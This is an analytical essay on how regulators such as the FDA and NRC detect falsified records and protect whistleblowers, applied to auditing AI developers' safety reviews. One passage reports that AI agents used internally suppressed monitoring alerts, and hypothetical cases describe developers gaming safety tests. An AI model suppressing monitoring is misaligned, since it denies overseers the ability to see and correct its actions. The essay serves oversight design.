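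The company acknowledged in its reply, quoted in the FDA's *Global Calcium Pvt. Limited* (2025), that its head of production had directed staff to create false records so that the company could claim incentives for production at a particular plant. It said staff had deleted the spreadsheets, which it described as personal notes with no bearing on quality, to "avoid unwanted conversation" with the inspectors. The FDA could not test this explanation without the files.

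### From observations to sanctions

Before leaving the site, inspectors give the company a written list of their observations, called a Form 483. The observations are not a final decision by the agency, and the company can dispute them. Interpharm, Global Calcium, Fareva and Auriga Research, an Indian testing laboratory, all replied 21 days after their inspections ended.

A good reply explains how far a problem extends and gives evidence that the company has begun to fix it. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that tracks FDA enforcement, found that the agency's drug center had judged the company's reply inadequate in the vast majority of its warning letters that year. Fareva, for example, promised new particle counters and more training. The FDA objected that the company had not committed to assessing batches already on the market, and that "retraining" was its only immediate remedy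 for what looked like data suppression.

If the FDA finds the reply inadequate, it can send the company a warning letter, which it publishes. The four companies above received their letters between five and a half months and a year after the inspection. The letter lists the violations, explains what was wrong with the reply and gives the company 15 working days to respond. Until the company corrects the violations, the FDA may withhold approval of new applications that list the company as a manufacturer.

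The agency can also place a foreign company on import alert, which allows officials to stop its shipments at the border. It can do this before it sends a warning letter. It placed Global Calcium on import alert on December 20, 2024, four weeks before the company's warning letter.

The government can also take a company to court. The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a letter to a small manufacturer in Michigan, warns that the company could face seizure of its products or an injunction. Some cases end in a consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce. The Indian drug maker Ranbaxy agreed to one in 2012.

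The sanction most relevant to false safety claims is the Application Integrity Policy, under which the FDA stops relying on a company's data. The policy grew out of a generic drug scandal. Congressional and FDA investigations that began in 1988 found that four FDA employees had accepted illegal gratuities and that eleven companies had falsified data in applications, according to the FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991).

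The FDA's Application Integrity Policy applies when wrongful acts raise significant questions about whether a company's data are reliable. The FDA can then defer its scientific review of the company's applications, without having to prove that every number in them is false, or begin withdrawing approvals it has already given. It publishes the names of these companies in its *Application Integrity Policy List*. To get its applications reviewed again, a company has to restore the agency's confidence through an internal review and a plan of correction.

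### What it takes to regain trust

Warning letters about bad records make detailed demands, because a company that falsified one record may have falsified others. Global Calcium had to account for every ingredient it had made for the US market over three years, including where and when it made each lot and whether more than one batch record existed. The FDA also asked for:

- an investigation of how far the inaccuracies extended, with a justification for excluding any part of the business;
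- interviews with current and former employees, preferably by an outside party;
- an assessment of the risks to patients;
- the employment status of everyone involved in fabricating records, and whether they could still influence data;
- a commitment to extensive annual audits by a consultant for at least two years after the corrections.

The FDA also asked whether Global Calcium would appoint a "Chief Integrity Officer" to receive anonymous complaints.

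The company had already assessed the effect on product quality, but the assessment relied partly on its own deficient records, and the FDA called it "inherently unreliable". A developer that found false entries in its test logs would have the same difficulty if it used those logs to argue that its models were safe.

A company can appear to meet such demands without finding out much. Inspectors returned to Global Calcium in January 2026, and the FDA's (2026) Form 483 describes several apparent shortcuts. The company had promised an outside review of all batches from 2022 to 2024, but only a sample from 2022 and 2023 had been evaluated. Its regular data-integrity check used a checklist to confirm that procedures were in place, without testing any raw data. It had put its anonymous complaint box at the main entrance, under a security camera.

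The inspectors also compared the company's water-sampling register with its biometric door system. Employees had signed for samples from a room on dates when the door system had no record of them entering it. They told the inspectors that they always used the biometric panel and took samples alone. In one case, the register named one employee at the exact minute the door system recorded another. The company was still investigating when the inspectors left, and nobody had identified an equipment fault. These observations are not final findings, but they suggest that a year of correction had not made the records reliable.

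### Laboratories for hire and records written by AI

Drug companies often pay outside laboratories to do their testing. The FDA treats such a laboratory as an extension of the manufacturer, so the manufacturer remains responsible. In 2026 the agency sent warning letters to several of them.

At Tentamus India, an inspector found two garbage bags of torn laboratory records, according to the FDA's warning letter, *Tentamus India Private Limited* (2026). The bags held original data from a study whose official record contained only handwritten values. A summary of the letter, *FDA Warning Letter* (2026), reports that staff were trying to remove the bags as the inspection began. They had also signed maintenance records in advance, backdated data and kept results in personal diaries. The company argued that the documents in the bags did not concern drugs for the United States. The FDA replied that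 the practice cast doubt on all the site's data.

Auriga Research reported final microbe counts, but some of the raw-data sheets behind them had blank spaces where staff should have made entries. The FDA's *Auriga Research Pvt. Ltd* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that this reflected a gap in its procedures and culture "rather than individual misconduct". Auriga also repeated failed tests. In one case, a sample failed its first test, a follow-up test and five repeats, and the laboratory discarded all the results without adequate scientific justification. In another, staff changed instruments after several failures and reported a pass.

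The FDA calls this "testing into compliance". Suppose a bad batch has a 10% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the laboratory tests it seven times and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. A report that mentions only the passing test would badly mislead readers about the batch, even if it described that test accurately.

The FDA's *Microbiological Testing & Consulting, LLC* (2026) concerns a laboratory in Illinois. RAPS's *FDA warns device maker, contract testing lab for GMP violations* reported that the laboratory could not produce records of staff training in good manufacturing practice.

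Purolea, a Michigan drugmaker, used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. When inspectors pointed out that it had not done a required check of its manufacturing process, the company replied that the AI agent had never told it the check was required. The FDA cited it for failing to review the AI-generated documents. Purolea had stopped making drugs by then, and the FDA wrote that if production resumed, an authorised person in the quality unit would have to clear any such output.

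DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the Purolea letter as the first time the FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reported that three earlier letters had mentioned AI but this was the first to go into detail, according to the consultant Asa Waldstein. The letter does not accuse Purolea of using AI to invent test results. Its main lesson for record-keeping is that a person has to take responsibility for a document, no matter who or what wrote it.

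### How much falsification goes unseen

*Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters* (Hartmann and Oestreich, 2026) reported that the FDA sent 303 warning letters about drugs and biological products in fiscal 2025, up 59% from 190 the year before. Most of the increase had little to do with laboratory records. Only 135 of the letters followed inspections, while 143 came from reviews of websites, labels and advertising.

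It is harder to say how many of the letters concerned data integrity. Certainty Software (2026), a vendor of inspection software, puts the share at 15% for fiscal 2025. That would be about 45 letters if the share is of all 303, but only about 20 if it is of those that followed inspections. Hartmann and Oestreich count citations by section of the regulations, and no single section corresponds to data integrity. They found 62 letters citing the rule on the quality unit's responsibilities and 47 citing the rule on investigations, but a company can break either rule without altering any data.

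Counting by section can also miss serious cases. The fiscal 2025 letter to Global Calcium describes falsification of records that the company admitted, but it cites no section of the drug regulations for it. Part 211 covers finished drugs, and the company makes ingredients. A search for section numbers would therefore miss a letter that a researcher who read it would count as a data-integrity case.

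Even a perfect count of letters would not establish how common falsification is, because the number of cases the FDA finds also depends on what share of the falsifying sites it inspects and how often its inspectors notice. A rise in letters may therefore reflect only more inspections. Twenty cases could mean that 40 sites falsified records and the FDA inspected half of them and missed nothing, or that 400 sites did so and the FDA inspected a tenth of them and noticed half the time. The letters lack the figures needed to tell which is the case.

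The published cases also overrepresent people who left traces. Interpharm's software logged the deletions, and Tentamus had not yet thrown out its garbage bags. A laboratory that never recorded its failed tests would be much harder to catch. Problems may also last for years. At Global Calcium, according to Chapman, writing for the data company Redica, a five-day inspection in February 2019 found data-integrity shortcomings more than five years before the inspection that uncovered the false production records. Surprise visits can make detection more likely, as can comparison with evidence from outside the laboratory, which exposed fabricated tests at the research company Cetero.

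### Record rules for an AI safety review

Most of the FDA's rules have a straightforward equivalent for AI developers.

| Drug rule | Equivalent for a safety review |
|---|---|
| Every action is attributable to one person | Log which employee or AI agent ran each test or changed a result, and name an employee responsible for each agent |
| Staff record work as they do it | Log every run when it starts, including runs that crash or that staff stop early |
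| The company keeps originals | Keep the model's full answers, the grading instructions and an identifier for the exact weights |
| Records include all tests | Show the review body every run of a required test, with a written reason for setting any aside |
| Administrators are independent | Give control of the log to people outside the teams that build, test and sell the model |
| Someone reviews the audit trail before release | Have a second person read the history of changes before the review body decides |
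| Inspectors can copy records, including emails that authorise release | Preserve messages that approve or exempt a model, and let a regulator copy them |

Original records matter because a safety score depends on how someone graded the answers, much as an impurity reading depends on where an analyst drew the edges of a peak. If Corvane changed its grading instructions after C5 did badly, a table of final scores would not show the change. A reviewer who had the full answers and both sets of instructions could regrade the test and compare the results.

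The rules should cover safeguards as well as tests. The flag that switched off Anthropic's biological filters on its feedback platforms also switched off the logging there. A separate audit trail of changes to settings would have recorded who set the flag and when. If someone had reviewed that trail every month, the gap might not have lasted for most of a year.

Deciding which tests count would be harder. The FDA treats data as an official record as soon as staff generate them to satisfy a requirement. AI developers run many informal tests during training, and treating each one as part of a safety review would be burdensome. But if the rules covered only official runs, Corvane could try the official questions on a nearly identical model, find the settings that gave the most reassuring score and then use them in a single official run. Drug laboratories have done something similar by testing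 real samples during supposed equipment checks, which the FDA prohibits. A reasonable rule would require AI developers to log every run that uses the official questions, whatever the run is called.

Some answers in the log would be dangerous, such as working instructions for a biological weapon. Restricting access to these answers is better than deleting them, because a reviewer with clearance can still check them. AI agents that run tests should not be able to edit or erase the log, especially since OpenAI has reported that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts. Tamper-evident logs could make secret changes easier to detect.

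Good records would have helped Helen Toner when she checked the GPT-4 approvals, but she still had to ask for them. In the drug industry, the FDA asks for records, and it has strong sanctions because companies need its approval to sell new drugs. AI developers in the United States generally don't need a regulator's approval to release a model, so an equivalent of the Application Integrity Policy would have no applications to delay. Lawmakers could instead let a regulator reject a developer's own test results in its required filings and make the developer pay for independent tests until its records were reliable again.

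## Checking records against independent evidence

Rules like the FDA's make it hard to alter a record secretly, but they do little to stop someone from writing a false one. Suppose the secretary of Corvane's review body writes minutes for a meeting that never took place. She writes them on the day of the supposed meeting, under her own login, and never edits them. The audit trail will look normal because it can show only who typed the minutes and when.

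To catch the secretary, an investigator needs an independent trace, which is evidence of an event that the author of the official record does not control. The door system may have no entry for three of the five members that day, and the video-call software may have no record of a call. She could have prevented this only by thinking of both systems beforehand and getting access to them.

### Operators' rounds at nuclear plants

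Operators at a nuclear plant walk regular rounds and log the condition of the equipment in each area. On March 1, 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared one operator's log with the security department's card-key records. The operator had written "SAT", for satisfactory, for some areas that he had not entered, according to the card-key records. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-30* (1992), which warned the industry about falsified plant records, begins with this case.

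Seabrook's owner appointed a team that interviewed staff, reviewed records dating back to the plant's full-power licence, and found more discrepancies. Some involved licensed operators, and some were violations of the technical specifications, the detailed operating requirements in a plant's licence. Random checks at the Haddam Neck plant found nothing, but at Millstone several operators had logged rounds they had not completed. Oyster Creek was already randomly comparing door records with logged rounds, and it found several more cases.

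The notice also describes a case that door records would probably have missed, because they show that someone entered a room but not what they did there. Two technicians at the Vogtle plant in Georgia tested part of the system that shuts down the reactor, did not follow the procedure properly, and then made up the data for the calibration sheet.

The NRC then had its inspectors check the accuracy of logs at plants across the country. About 30 sites had at least one discrepancy between the security computer and the logs, according to *Verification of Plant Records (Generic Letter 93-03)*, which the NRC sent to plant owners in October 1993. This figure is a poor measure of how common false entries were, because plants differed in how many areas had card readers, and some that found one discrepancy went on to check many more records. A plant with few readers could have found no discrepancies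 because it had little to compare.

Some of the false entries had causes other than laziness or deceit. Some operators thought their signature meant only that somebody had done the round. At one plant, workers could not reasonably have finished their rounds in the time allowed, partly because they had to keep changing in and out of protective clothing. A mismatch with the door data proves that an entry is wrong but not why, so investigators still have to ask the person who signed it.

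The NRC issued a notice of violation, without a fine, to every company with falsified logs. It took no action against individuals because their employers had already disciplined them. It warned that it might act against individuals next time.

### The chemists at Cetero

Cetero Research ran a laboratory in Houston that measured drug levels in blood samples, often to show that a generic drug acts in the body like the original. After inspecting the laboratory in May 2010, the FDA (2010) issued a Form 483 that listed "falsified source records" as its first observation. Technicians were recorded as extracting drugs from samples when they were not in the building. In at least 1,900 instances between April 2005 and June 2009, card-key data showed that they arrived after the recorded start of the work. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA says Cetero faked docs, manipulated samples at lab* (2011),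 these cases occurred on weekends and holidays, and the chemists arrived more than an hour after the recorded start.

The count of 1,900 comes from Cetero's own investigation, which followed an employee's complaint. A second team of inspectors visited in December 2010, and the FDA reported that the extraction records it reviewed were falsified in the way the first form had described. That confirms the practice, but the inspectors cited only a few examples and did not repeat the full count.

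Earlier inspections of the paperwork had not exposed this. Patrick Stone, who led the May inspection, had visited the laboratory many times over the previous decade. In *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*, a ProPublica investigation published by Scientific American, he said that other laboratories handed over piles of records about failed tests and adjustments. Cetero's files, he said, were very clean, and there was "always something missing". The card-key data that contradicted the files had been accumulating for four years, but the two were compared only after the complaint.

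Cetero conceded misconduct but disputed its importance. Cetero Research (2011) said it had discovered the inaccurate times itself and reported them to the FDA. Its former lawyer blamed six chemists, whom the company fired, and said there was "zero evidence" that any test result was wrong. This defence has some merit, because a late arrival proves that the recorded time or name is false, but somebody may still have extracted the sample properly later that day.

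The FDA nonetheless could not rely on the studies as they stood. It told drug companies that they might have to repeat or confirm work done at Cetero between April 2005 and June 2010, according to an FDA notice. About 100 approved drugs had depended at least partly on the laboratory's tests. In 2012 the agency narrowed its demand, requiring companies to redo the studies from before March 2008 and get an independent audit of those from the following 18 months. It had found no sign of harm to patients.

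Cetero's computers also held a second, much less useful record. The laboratory's software had saved many "prep" runs, which chemists had allegedly used to adjust a test until it would pass. Cetero proposed reviewing these runs to settle the allegation. The FDA objected that nobody had recorded which samples went into them, so a reviewer could tell from the files that a machine had analysed something, but not what.

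### Resident inspectors and surprise visits

Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. They work at the plant every day, so they can watch a test and later compare what they saw with the log. Under Section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations, the company must give them office space and the same immediate access as its regular employees. Its staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC also limits how long an inspector can stay at one site, to reduce the risk that inspectors become too friendly with the people they are checking.

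A few inspectors, however, cannot watch hundreds of workers. The NRC already had resident inspectors in 1992, but Seabrook's own superintendent noticed the false rounds, using a computer record. Being on site helps most if inspectors can also consult such records whenever they like. An outside evaluator with standing access to an AI developer would be able to do the same.

Most inspectors only visit, and the company may know they are coming. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA's inspections of American drug plants were almost always unannounced, while foreign plants could get up to 12 weeks' notice. GAO warned that this might give manufacturers time to fix problems before the inspectors arrived. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) lists the FDA's practical reasons for the difference, including visas, travel,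 safety, translators, cost and the need to have the right records and people available.

There is little evidence that surprise inspections catch more than announced ones. In 2014 and 2015 the FDA tried short-notice and unannounced inspections in India. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press FDA Over Inadequate Inspection of Drug Manufacturing* describes the trial as apparently successful at exposing widespread misconduct, including falsified quality records. But the FDA had chosen sites where it already suspected significant problems, so its inspectors might have found a lot of misconduct even if they had given notice.

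A better-designed trial began in India and China in March 2022. The FDA plans about 250 unannounced inspections, with at most 72 hours' notice, and about 250 announced at least eight weeks ahead, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). The agency will compare what inspectors find and how much time and money they spend. The trial has moved slowly, partly because the FDA sends two people on each surprise visit for safety, while it used to send one on most inspections. In the first phase, inspectors arrived at one plant that had gone out of business. The FDA had completed about 61% of the planned inspections by October 2025 and about 62% by March 2026, according to Eglovitch's *FDA official* (2026).

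The FDA has expanded surprise inspections without waiting for the results. When it announced the change in May 2025, it pointed out that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often at foreign plants as at domestic ones, even though the foreign plants had advance notice. The plants differ in more than notice, so that comparison cannot isolate the effect of surprise. Miller and Zeta report in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* that the unannounced share of inspections by the FDA's India office rose from 47% in fiscal 2025 to 87% in the part of fiscal 2026 they cover, while the China office's share rose from 19% to 61%.

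How much a surprise inspection helps at an AI developer would depend on the claim being checked. An inspector who wants to know whether a safety filter is running should arrive without warning, because an engineer can switch it on in minutes. Advance notice matters much less if the evidence is a log that a cloud company has held for a year.

Inspectors also need to be able to read the evidence without the company's help. GAO found that the FDA relied on translators supplied by the foreign plants it was inspecting, which raised doubts about the accuracy of what inspectors heard. A similar problem would arise at an AI developer if inspectors had to ask the company's engineers to search the logs.

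### How many records to check

An inspector rarely has time to compare every record with independent traces. Suppose there are *N* records, *D* of them are false, and the inspector picks *n* at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one false record is

1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only true records.

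Suppose Corvane has 60 review records, three of which are false. If the inspector checks 10, the chance that all three are among the 50 she leaves unchecked is (50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58), or about 57%, so she has about a 43% chance of picking at least one false record. Checking 30 raises that chance to about 88%, and she would need to check 38 to get above 95%. If only one record were false, checking 30 would give her only a 50% chance of picking it.

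The formula applies only if she recognises every false record she examines. She probably won't if she only reads well-written minutes. Suppose that comparing records with door data and calendars exposes half of the false ones she examines. With a sample of 30, her chance of catching at least one of the three falls from 88% to about 58%. Even if she checked all 60 records this way, her chance would be 87.5%, slightly lower than if she checked 30 with a method that never fails. Better evidence can therefore help as much as doubling the sample.

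The inspector also has to choose the sample herself, after Corvane has completed the records. If Corvane knows in advance which 10 she will check, it can make sure those 10 are in order. She may want to check the most capable models every time and sample only the rest.

### Releases with no review

A sample drawn from a list of reviews cannot include a release that had no review. Suppose Corvane has released 64 model versions and reviewed 60 of them. An inspector could check all 60 reviews, find every one genuine, and learn nothing about the other four versions.

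A completeness check avoids this by starting from the releases. The inspector gets a list of everything Corvane put into use and looks for a review of each version, or a dated note explaining why it did not need one. She can do this for all 64, because matching two lists takes far less time than investigating a review. She can then ask Corvane to explain any version that has neither.

The FDA chooses drug plants for routine inspection from a catalogue that relies heavily on companies registering themselves. In January 2022 GAO reported that some plants were missing from it because their products reached the United States indirectly. For example, a Chinese plant might sell an ingredient to a German factory, which ships the finished over-the-counter medicine to America. The Chinese plant is subject to inspection, but if it hasn't registered, the FDA may not know it exists. FDA officials had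 come across such plants while inspecting others and believed the number was substantial.

The FDA has been better at removing plants that should not be in the catalogue than at finding plants that are missing from it. Its staff call newly registered plants to confirm that they ship drugs to the United States, but they can't call plants they don't know about. The gap is smaller for prescription drugs because a company applying for approval has to name the plants that make the ingredients, which gives the FDA a second list to compare with the catalogue.

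An AI inspector would likewise need a list of releases that does not come from the people who run the reviews. The list should identify each version by its exact weights and include models used only inside the company and models that partners run. If Microsoft ran the disputed test in India on its own systems, OpenAI's deployment logs might not have included it. The inspector can use customer bills and partners' usage records to find releases missing from the developer's own list.

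### Traces an AI developer leaves

Training, testing and releasing a model all leave records in systems that the people writing a safety review do not usually run. Arrangements differ between companies, but the table shows what is likely at a large developer.

| Trace | What it can help to check | Who usually controls it | How to preserve it before a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute logs, which list the jobs that ran on the company's chips | Whether tests took place, when, and on what scale | The infrastructure team, and the cloud company if the developer rents its chips | Require the cloud company by contract to keep its usage records; copy internal logs daily to storage that nobody can edit |
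| Test-run logs | Whether someone left out failed or repeated runs | The team that runs the tests | Send an entry to an archive outside the team as each run starts |
| Code and model-registry histories, which record changes to software and to the catalogue of saved models | Which version the company tested, and whether someone changed the grading or switched off a filter | Engineering teams, and sometimes an outside hosting company | Prevent anyone from rewriting the history; store regular copies elsewhere |
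| Calendar and message records | Whether the review body met, who attended, and what an executive had been told | The IT department and the software supplier, though users can often delete their own messages | Ban disappearing messages for review decisions; set a minimum storage period |
| Deployment logs | What the company released, when, and with which safeguards | The operations team, and any partner that runs the model | Copy them daily to an outside custodian; require partners to keep their own |

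Test-run logs are the weakest of these traces, because the people who run the tests may also write the report about them. Compute logs provide a partial check. Suppose Corvane reports that C5 answered 2,000 biology questions ten times each, at an average of 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per answer. That comes to about 100 million tokens. If the compute logs for the week of the test account for only 4 million, most of the answers in the report cannot have come from that week's runs.

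But the log has to identify the exact weights and the version of the test. Otherwise a developer could produce a convincing amount of activity by running something else, and the log would be no more useful than Cetero's "prep" runs.

A trace may also be independent of one person but not of another. The infrastructure team's logs are good evidence against a dishonest tester, who cannot change them, but weaker evidence against a chief executive, who could order the team to delete them. A copy held by another company is safer, though less so if that company is a major investor in the developer or helped to release the model.

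Developers need to make these arrangements early because, in the United States, a company's general duty to preserve evidence usually begins only when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit or an investigation. By then, its systems may have automatically deleted old logs. Keeping records for only a few months would not be enough. Investigators at Cetero needed door records more than four years old, and Mira Murati testified about the disputed legal exemption more than two years after the event. Five years, the period SB 53 sets for redacted documents, would have covered both cases.

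A real meeting may leave no trace in some records. Members of a review body may have met by phone, or one may have followed a colleague through a door without using a card. An investigator should look for several traces of the same event and ask the people involved before concluding that it did not happen. If the calendar, door system and message records all show no sign of a meeting, and no member can describe it, an innocent explanation becomes hard to believe.

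Storing all this material is risky because staff messages contain private conversations. An outside custodian could hold encrypted copies without being able to read them. An investigator would then ask for the records for a particular model and week, and the developer would have to supply the key to only those records.

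## Whistleblower channels

A log can show that a review body never met, but not that a manager told the staff to pretend it had. Investigators usually learn about such instructions from an employee. At Cetero, nobody compared the files with the door records until an employee complained.

### What insiders know

Some false claims are made only in speech, such as Sam Altman's disputed remark to Mira Murati about a legal exemption. If she then sent the model to the safety board, as she says, the file would show an ordinary review, and an inspector would have no reason to suspect that the conversation had taken place.

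Insiders can also explain records that look innocent. Suppose the test log for Corvane's model C5 shows a failed run, a repeat and a pass. The tester may know that the head of product threatened to end his contract if the model failed again. An engineer may have told the same executive on Monday that a required filter was off, before the executive assured a customer on Tuesday that it was on. Her account is evidence of what the executive knew. The NRC's staff could not prove such knowledge in its case against David Geisen of Davis-Besse.

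A tip also helps an inspector choose what to check. If three of Corvane's 60 review records are false, a random sample of 10 has about a 43% chance of including at least one of them. Suppose all three are among the 12 records from that spring, and an employee says only that something was wrong with the spring reviews. The inspector can then check six of those 12 at random and have about a 91% chance of including at least one false record.

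Insiders can be wrong, because they often see only part of a decision and some have a grievance or a competing business. In a good channel, investigators therefore treat a report as a reason to look for evidence.

### A report to the nuclear regulator

If a technician at a nuclear plant suspects that her colleagues sign for tests they have not done, she can tell the resident inspector, call the hotline of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or write to one of its offices. She does not need proof. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* defines an allegation as an assertion of "impropriety or inadequacy" in regulated work that nobody has yet established as valid.

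Staff write down each of the whistleblower's concerns separately. Within about 30 days, they normally send her a letter restating the concerns so that she can correct any misunderstanding.

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) share a whistleblower's name only with colleagues who need it and ordinarily do not give it to her employer. But the NRC may have to reveal her identity because of an urgent danger, a court order, or an investigation into deliberate wrongdoing. If she complains of retaliation, investigators have to name her to ask the company why it punished her. She can report anonymously instead, but then the staff cannot ask her questions. In 2024 someone anonymously reported that workers at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois were afraid to raise concerns, and the NRC could not evaluate the report because it was too vague.

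A panel of NRC managers then decides how to proceed. It can send inspectors to check a technical problem or refer suspected deliberate misconduct to the agency's investigators. It can also ask the company to investigate and report back, but it generally avoids this if the request would expose the technician or go to the managers she has accused. The NRC updates her about every six months while the case stays open, and writes to her at the end with its findings.

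The whistleblower learns whether the agency confirmed her concern and can object if it misunderstood her, though she may never know what sanction, if any, a named colleague received.

### Protection from retaliation

Section 50.7 of the NRC's regulations prohibits licensees, applicants and their contractors from punishing an employee for reporting a suspected violation to the NRC or to the employer. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in an unlawful practice after pointing out that it is unlawful, or who testify to Congress. A company may not use a contract or settlement to stop employees from doing any of these things. An employee who deliberately caused a violation without the employer's direction has no protection.

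The NRC can fine a company for retaliation but cannot give the technician her job back. She has to file a complaint for that with the Department of Labor within 180 days, under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. She must show that her report contributed to the employer's decision to punish her. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. If she wins, the department can order reinstatement, back pay and damages.

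This division of the burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. A company may have found a real breach of its rules that it would have overlooked in an employee who had not raised concerns. Under section 211, the company has to prove more than the breach itself.

### How often the NRC confirms a report

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024 and 268 in 2023. Each allegation usually contains one to three concerns. In 2024, the agency substantiated 18% of concerns about reactors and 39% of those about other users of nuclear materials, such as fuel factories and hospitals, though some were still open. The five-year averages were about 22% for reactors and 47% for other users.

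Companies themselves reported 48% of the concerns about wrongdoing, a category that covers falsification, other deliberate violations and careless disregard. Managers often notify the NRC when they begin an internal investigation of their staff, so the programme also receives cases that companies have already found.

Retaliation complaints fare worse. To get an investigation, a worker must offer facts suggesting that she raised a safety concern, that the people who punished her knew about it, and that they punished her at least partly because of it. In 2024, only 41% of the retaliation concerns about reactors passed this test. By the end of April 2025, the agency had not substantiated any of the 2024 retaliation concerns, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Workers had withdrawn 83% of the concerns that passed the test and were closed. Morgan Lewis reported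 that retaliation investigations rose in fiscal 2025 but stayed well below pre-pandemic levels.

These figures cannot show how many workers kept quiet. The NRC therefore also watches for sudden changes at individual sites, and updates its public statistics for each licensee every month. Allegations from people working at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024. One inspection team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection and concluded that staff felt free to raise concerns. A separate team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and found that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their managers because of senior management's behavior.

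The two results are compatible because the teams spoke to different departments. Likewise, a company-wide survey at an AI developer could be reassuring even if the safety team is frightened.

A follow-up inspection at Saint Lucie in March 2025 found no new problems. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists 21 allegations from all outside sources in 2024, three in 2025, and two in the first half of 2026. Conditions may have improved, or some operators may have given up on reporting. The NRC had confirmed the problem in operations but did not send the company a formal "chilling effect letter" about it in 2024.

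### Ranbaxy and Dinesh Thakur

The case of the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy shows what one insider can expose, and how long a regulator can take to act. Dinesh Thakur managed research information at the company. In 2004 his superior, Rajinder Kumar, asked him to find out how far its applications to regulators relied on false data. In *Dirty Medicine* (Fortune, 2013), the journalist Katherine Eban reported that Thakur's team found fabricated data behind more than 200 products in more than 40 countries.

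Kumar took the findings to a board committee and later resigned. Thakur left in April 2005. He wrote to the FDA under a pseudonym that August.

The FDA inspected a Ranbaxy plant in early 2006, and federal agents searched the company's American headquarters in 2007. The FDA blocked imports of about 30 Ranbaxy drugs in September 2008. In February 2009 it applied its Application Integrity Policy to one plant, three and a half years after Thakur's first message.

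In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including false statements to the FDA. It had misreported when it carried out stability tests, which show whether a drug keeps its strength over time. Some tests that should have been months apart took place on the same day or within a few days of one another. The company paid $150 million in a criminal fine and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims. The government did not charge any executives.

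Thakur had sued in 2007 under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when it has been defrauded and keep part of the money recovered. He received about $48.6 million, roughly a fifth of the federal share of the civil settlement. But he had no assurance of any payment when he first wrote to the FDA, and the settlement came nearly eight years later.

### Research on whistleblowing

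In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. No single group dominated. Employees accounted for 17% of the cases, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%.

"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" also examines whether rewards encourage employees to report fraud. The government pays for a large share of American health care, so employees in that industry often have a chance of an award under the False Claims Act. Employees revealed 41% of the health-care frauds in the paper's sample and 14% of the frauds in other industries. The difference suggests that money matters, but health-care fraud may also be easier for employees to see, and the sample contained few health-care cases.

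Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated how much fraud nobody detects. Their method, in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), depends on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Its clients had to find new auditors, and investors and regulators examined them unusually closely. Let *f* be the share of companies committing fraud, *d* the ordinary chance of detection and *a* the chance for former Andersen clients. If both groups were equally dishonest beforehand, the ratio of detected fraud in the two groups is

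(*f* × *d*) / (*f* × *a*) = *d* / *a*.

The unknown amount of fraud cancels out of the ratio. Because *a* cannot exceed one, *d* cannot exceed the ratio, which was about one third, so at least two thirds of frauds ordinarily went undetected. From this they estimated that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. This estimate would be too high if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies, but they tested for that possibility and found no support for it.

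Nobody has a comparable estimate for false claims about AI safety reviews. There are too few large developers, and no event like Andersen's collapse has exposed some of them to much closer scrutiny than the rest.

Internal channels seem useful too. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than 1.2 million internal reports from American public companies. Their *Research: Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* (2018) found that an increase of one standard deviation in use of the internal reporting system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years. The study does not prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage more reports and get sued less. But it is evidence against the idea that many internal reports are a sign of a bad company.

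### False reports, secrets and retaliation

Companies reasonably worry about false accusations, and most concerns about nuclear reactors are never confirmed. But an unconfirmed concern may be true and too vague to check, or it may describe something real that broke no rule. An innocent company mostly loses the time it spends answering questions, if the regulator keeps the accusation private until it has evidence. Laws can also limit protection to whistleblowers who have reasonable grounds for their belief.

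Leaks are more serious at an AI developer than at most companies because test files may contain instructions for a cyberattack, and a description of a training method could be very valuable to a competitor. But someone reporting a false claim about review status rarely needs to disclose either. For example, the statement "The review body never discussed C5" reveals no technical secret. Since 2016, American trade-secret law has also given individuals immunity for disclosing a secret confidentially to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It offers no similar immunity for disclosures to journalists.

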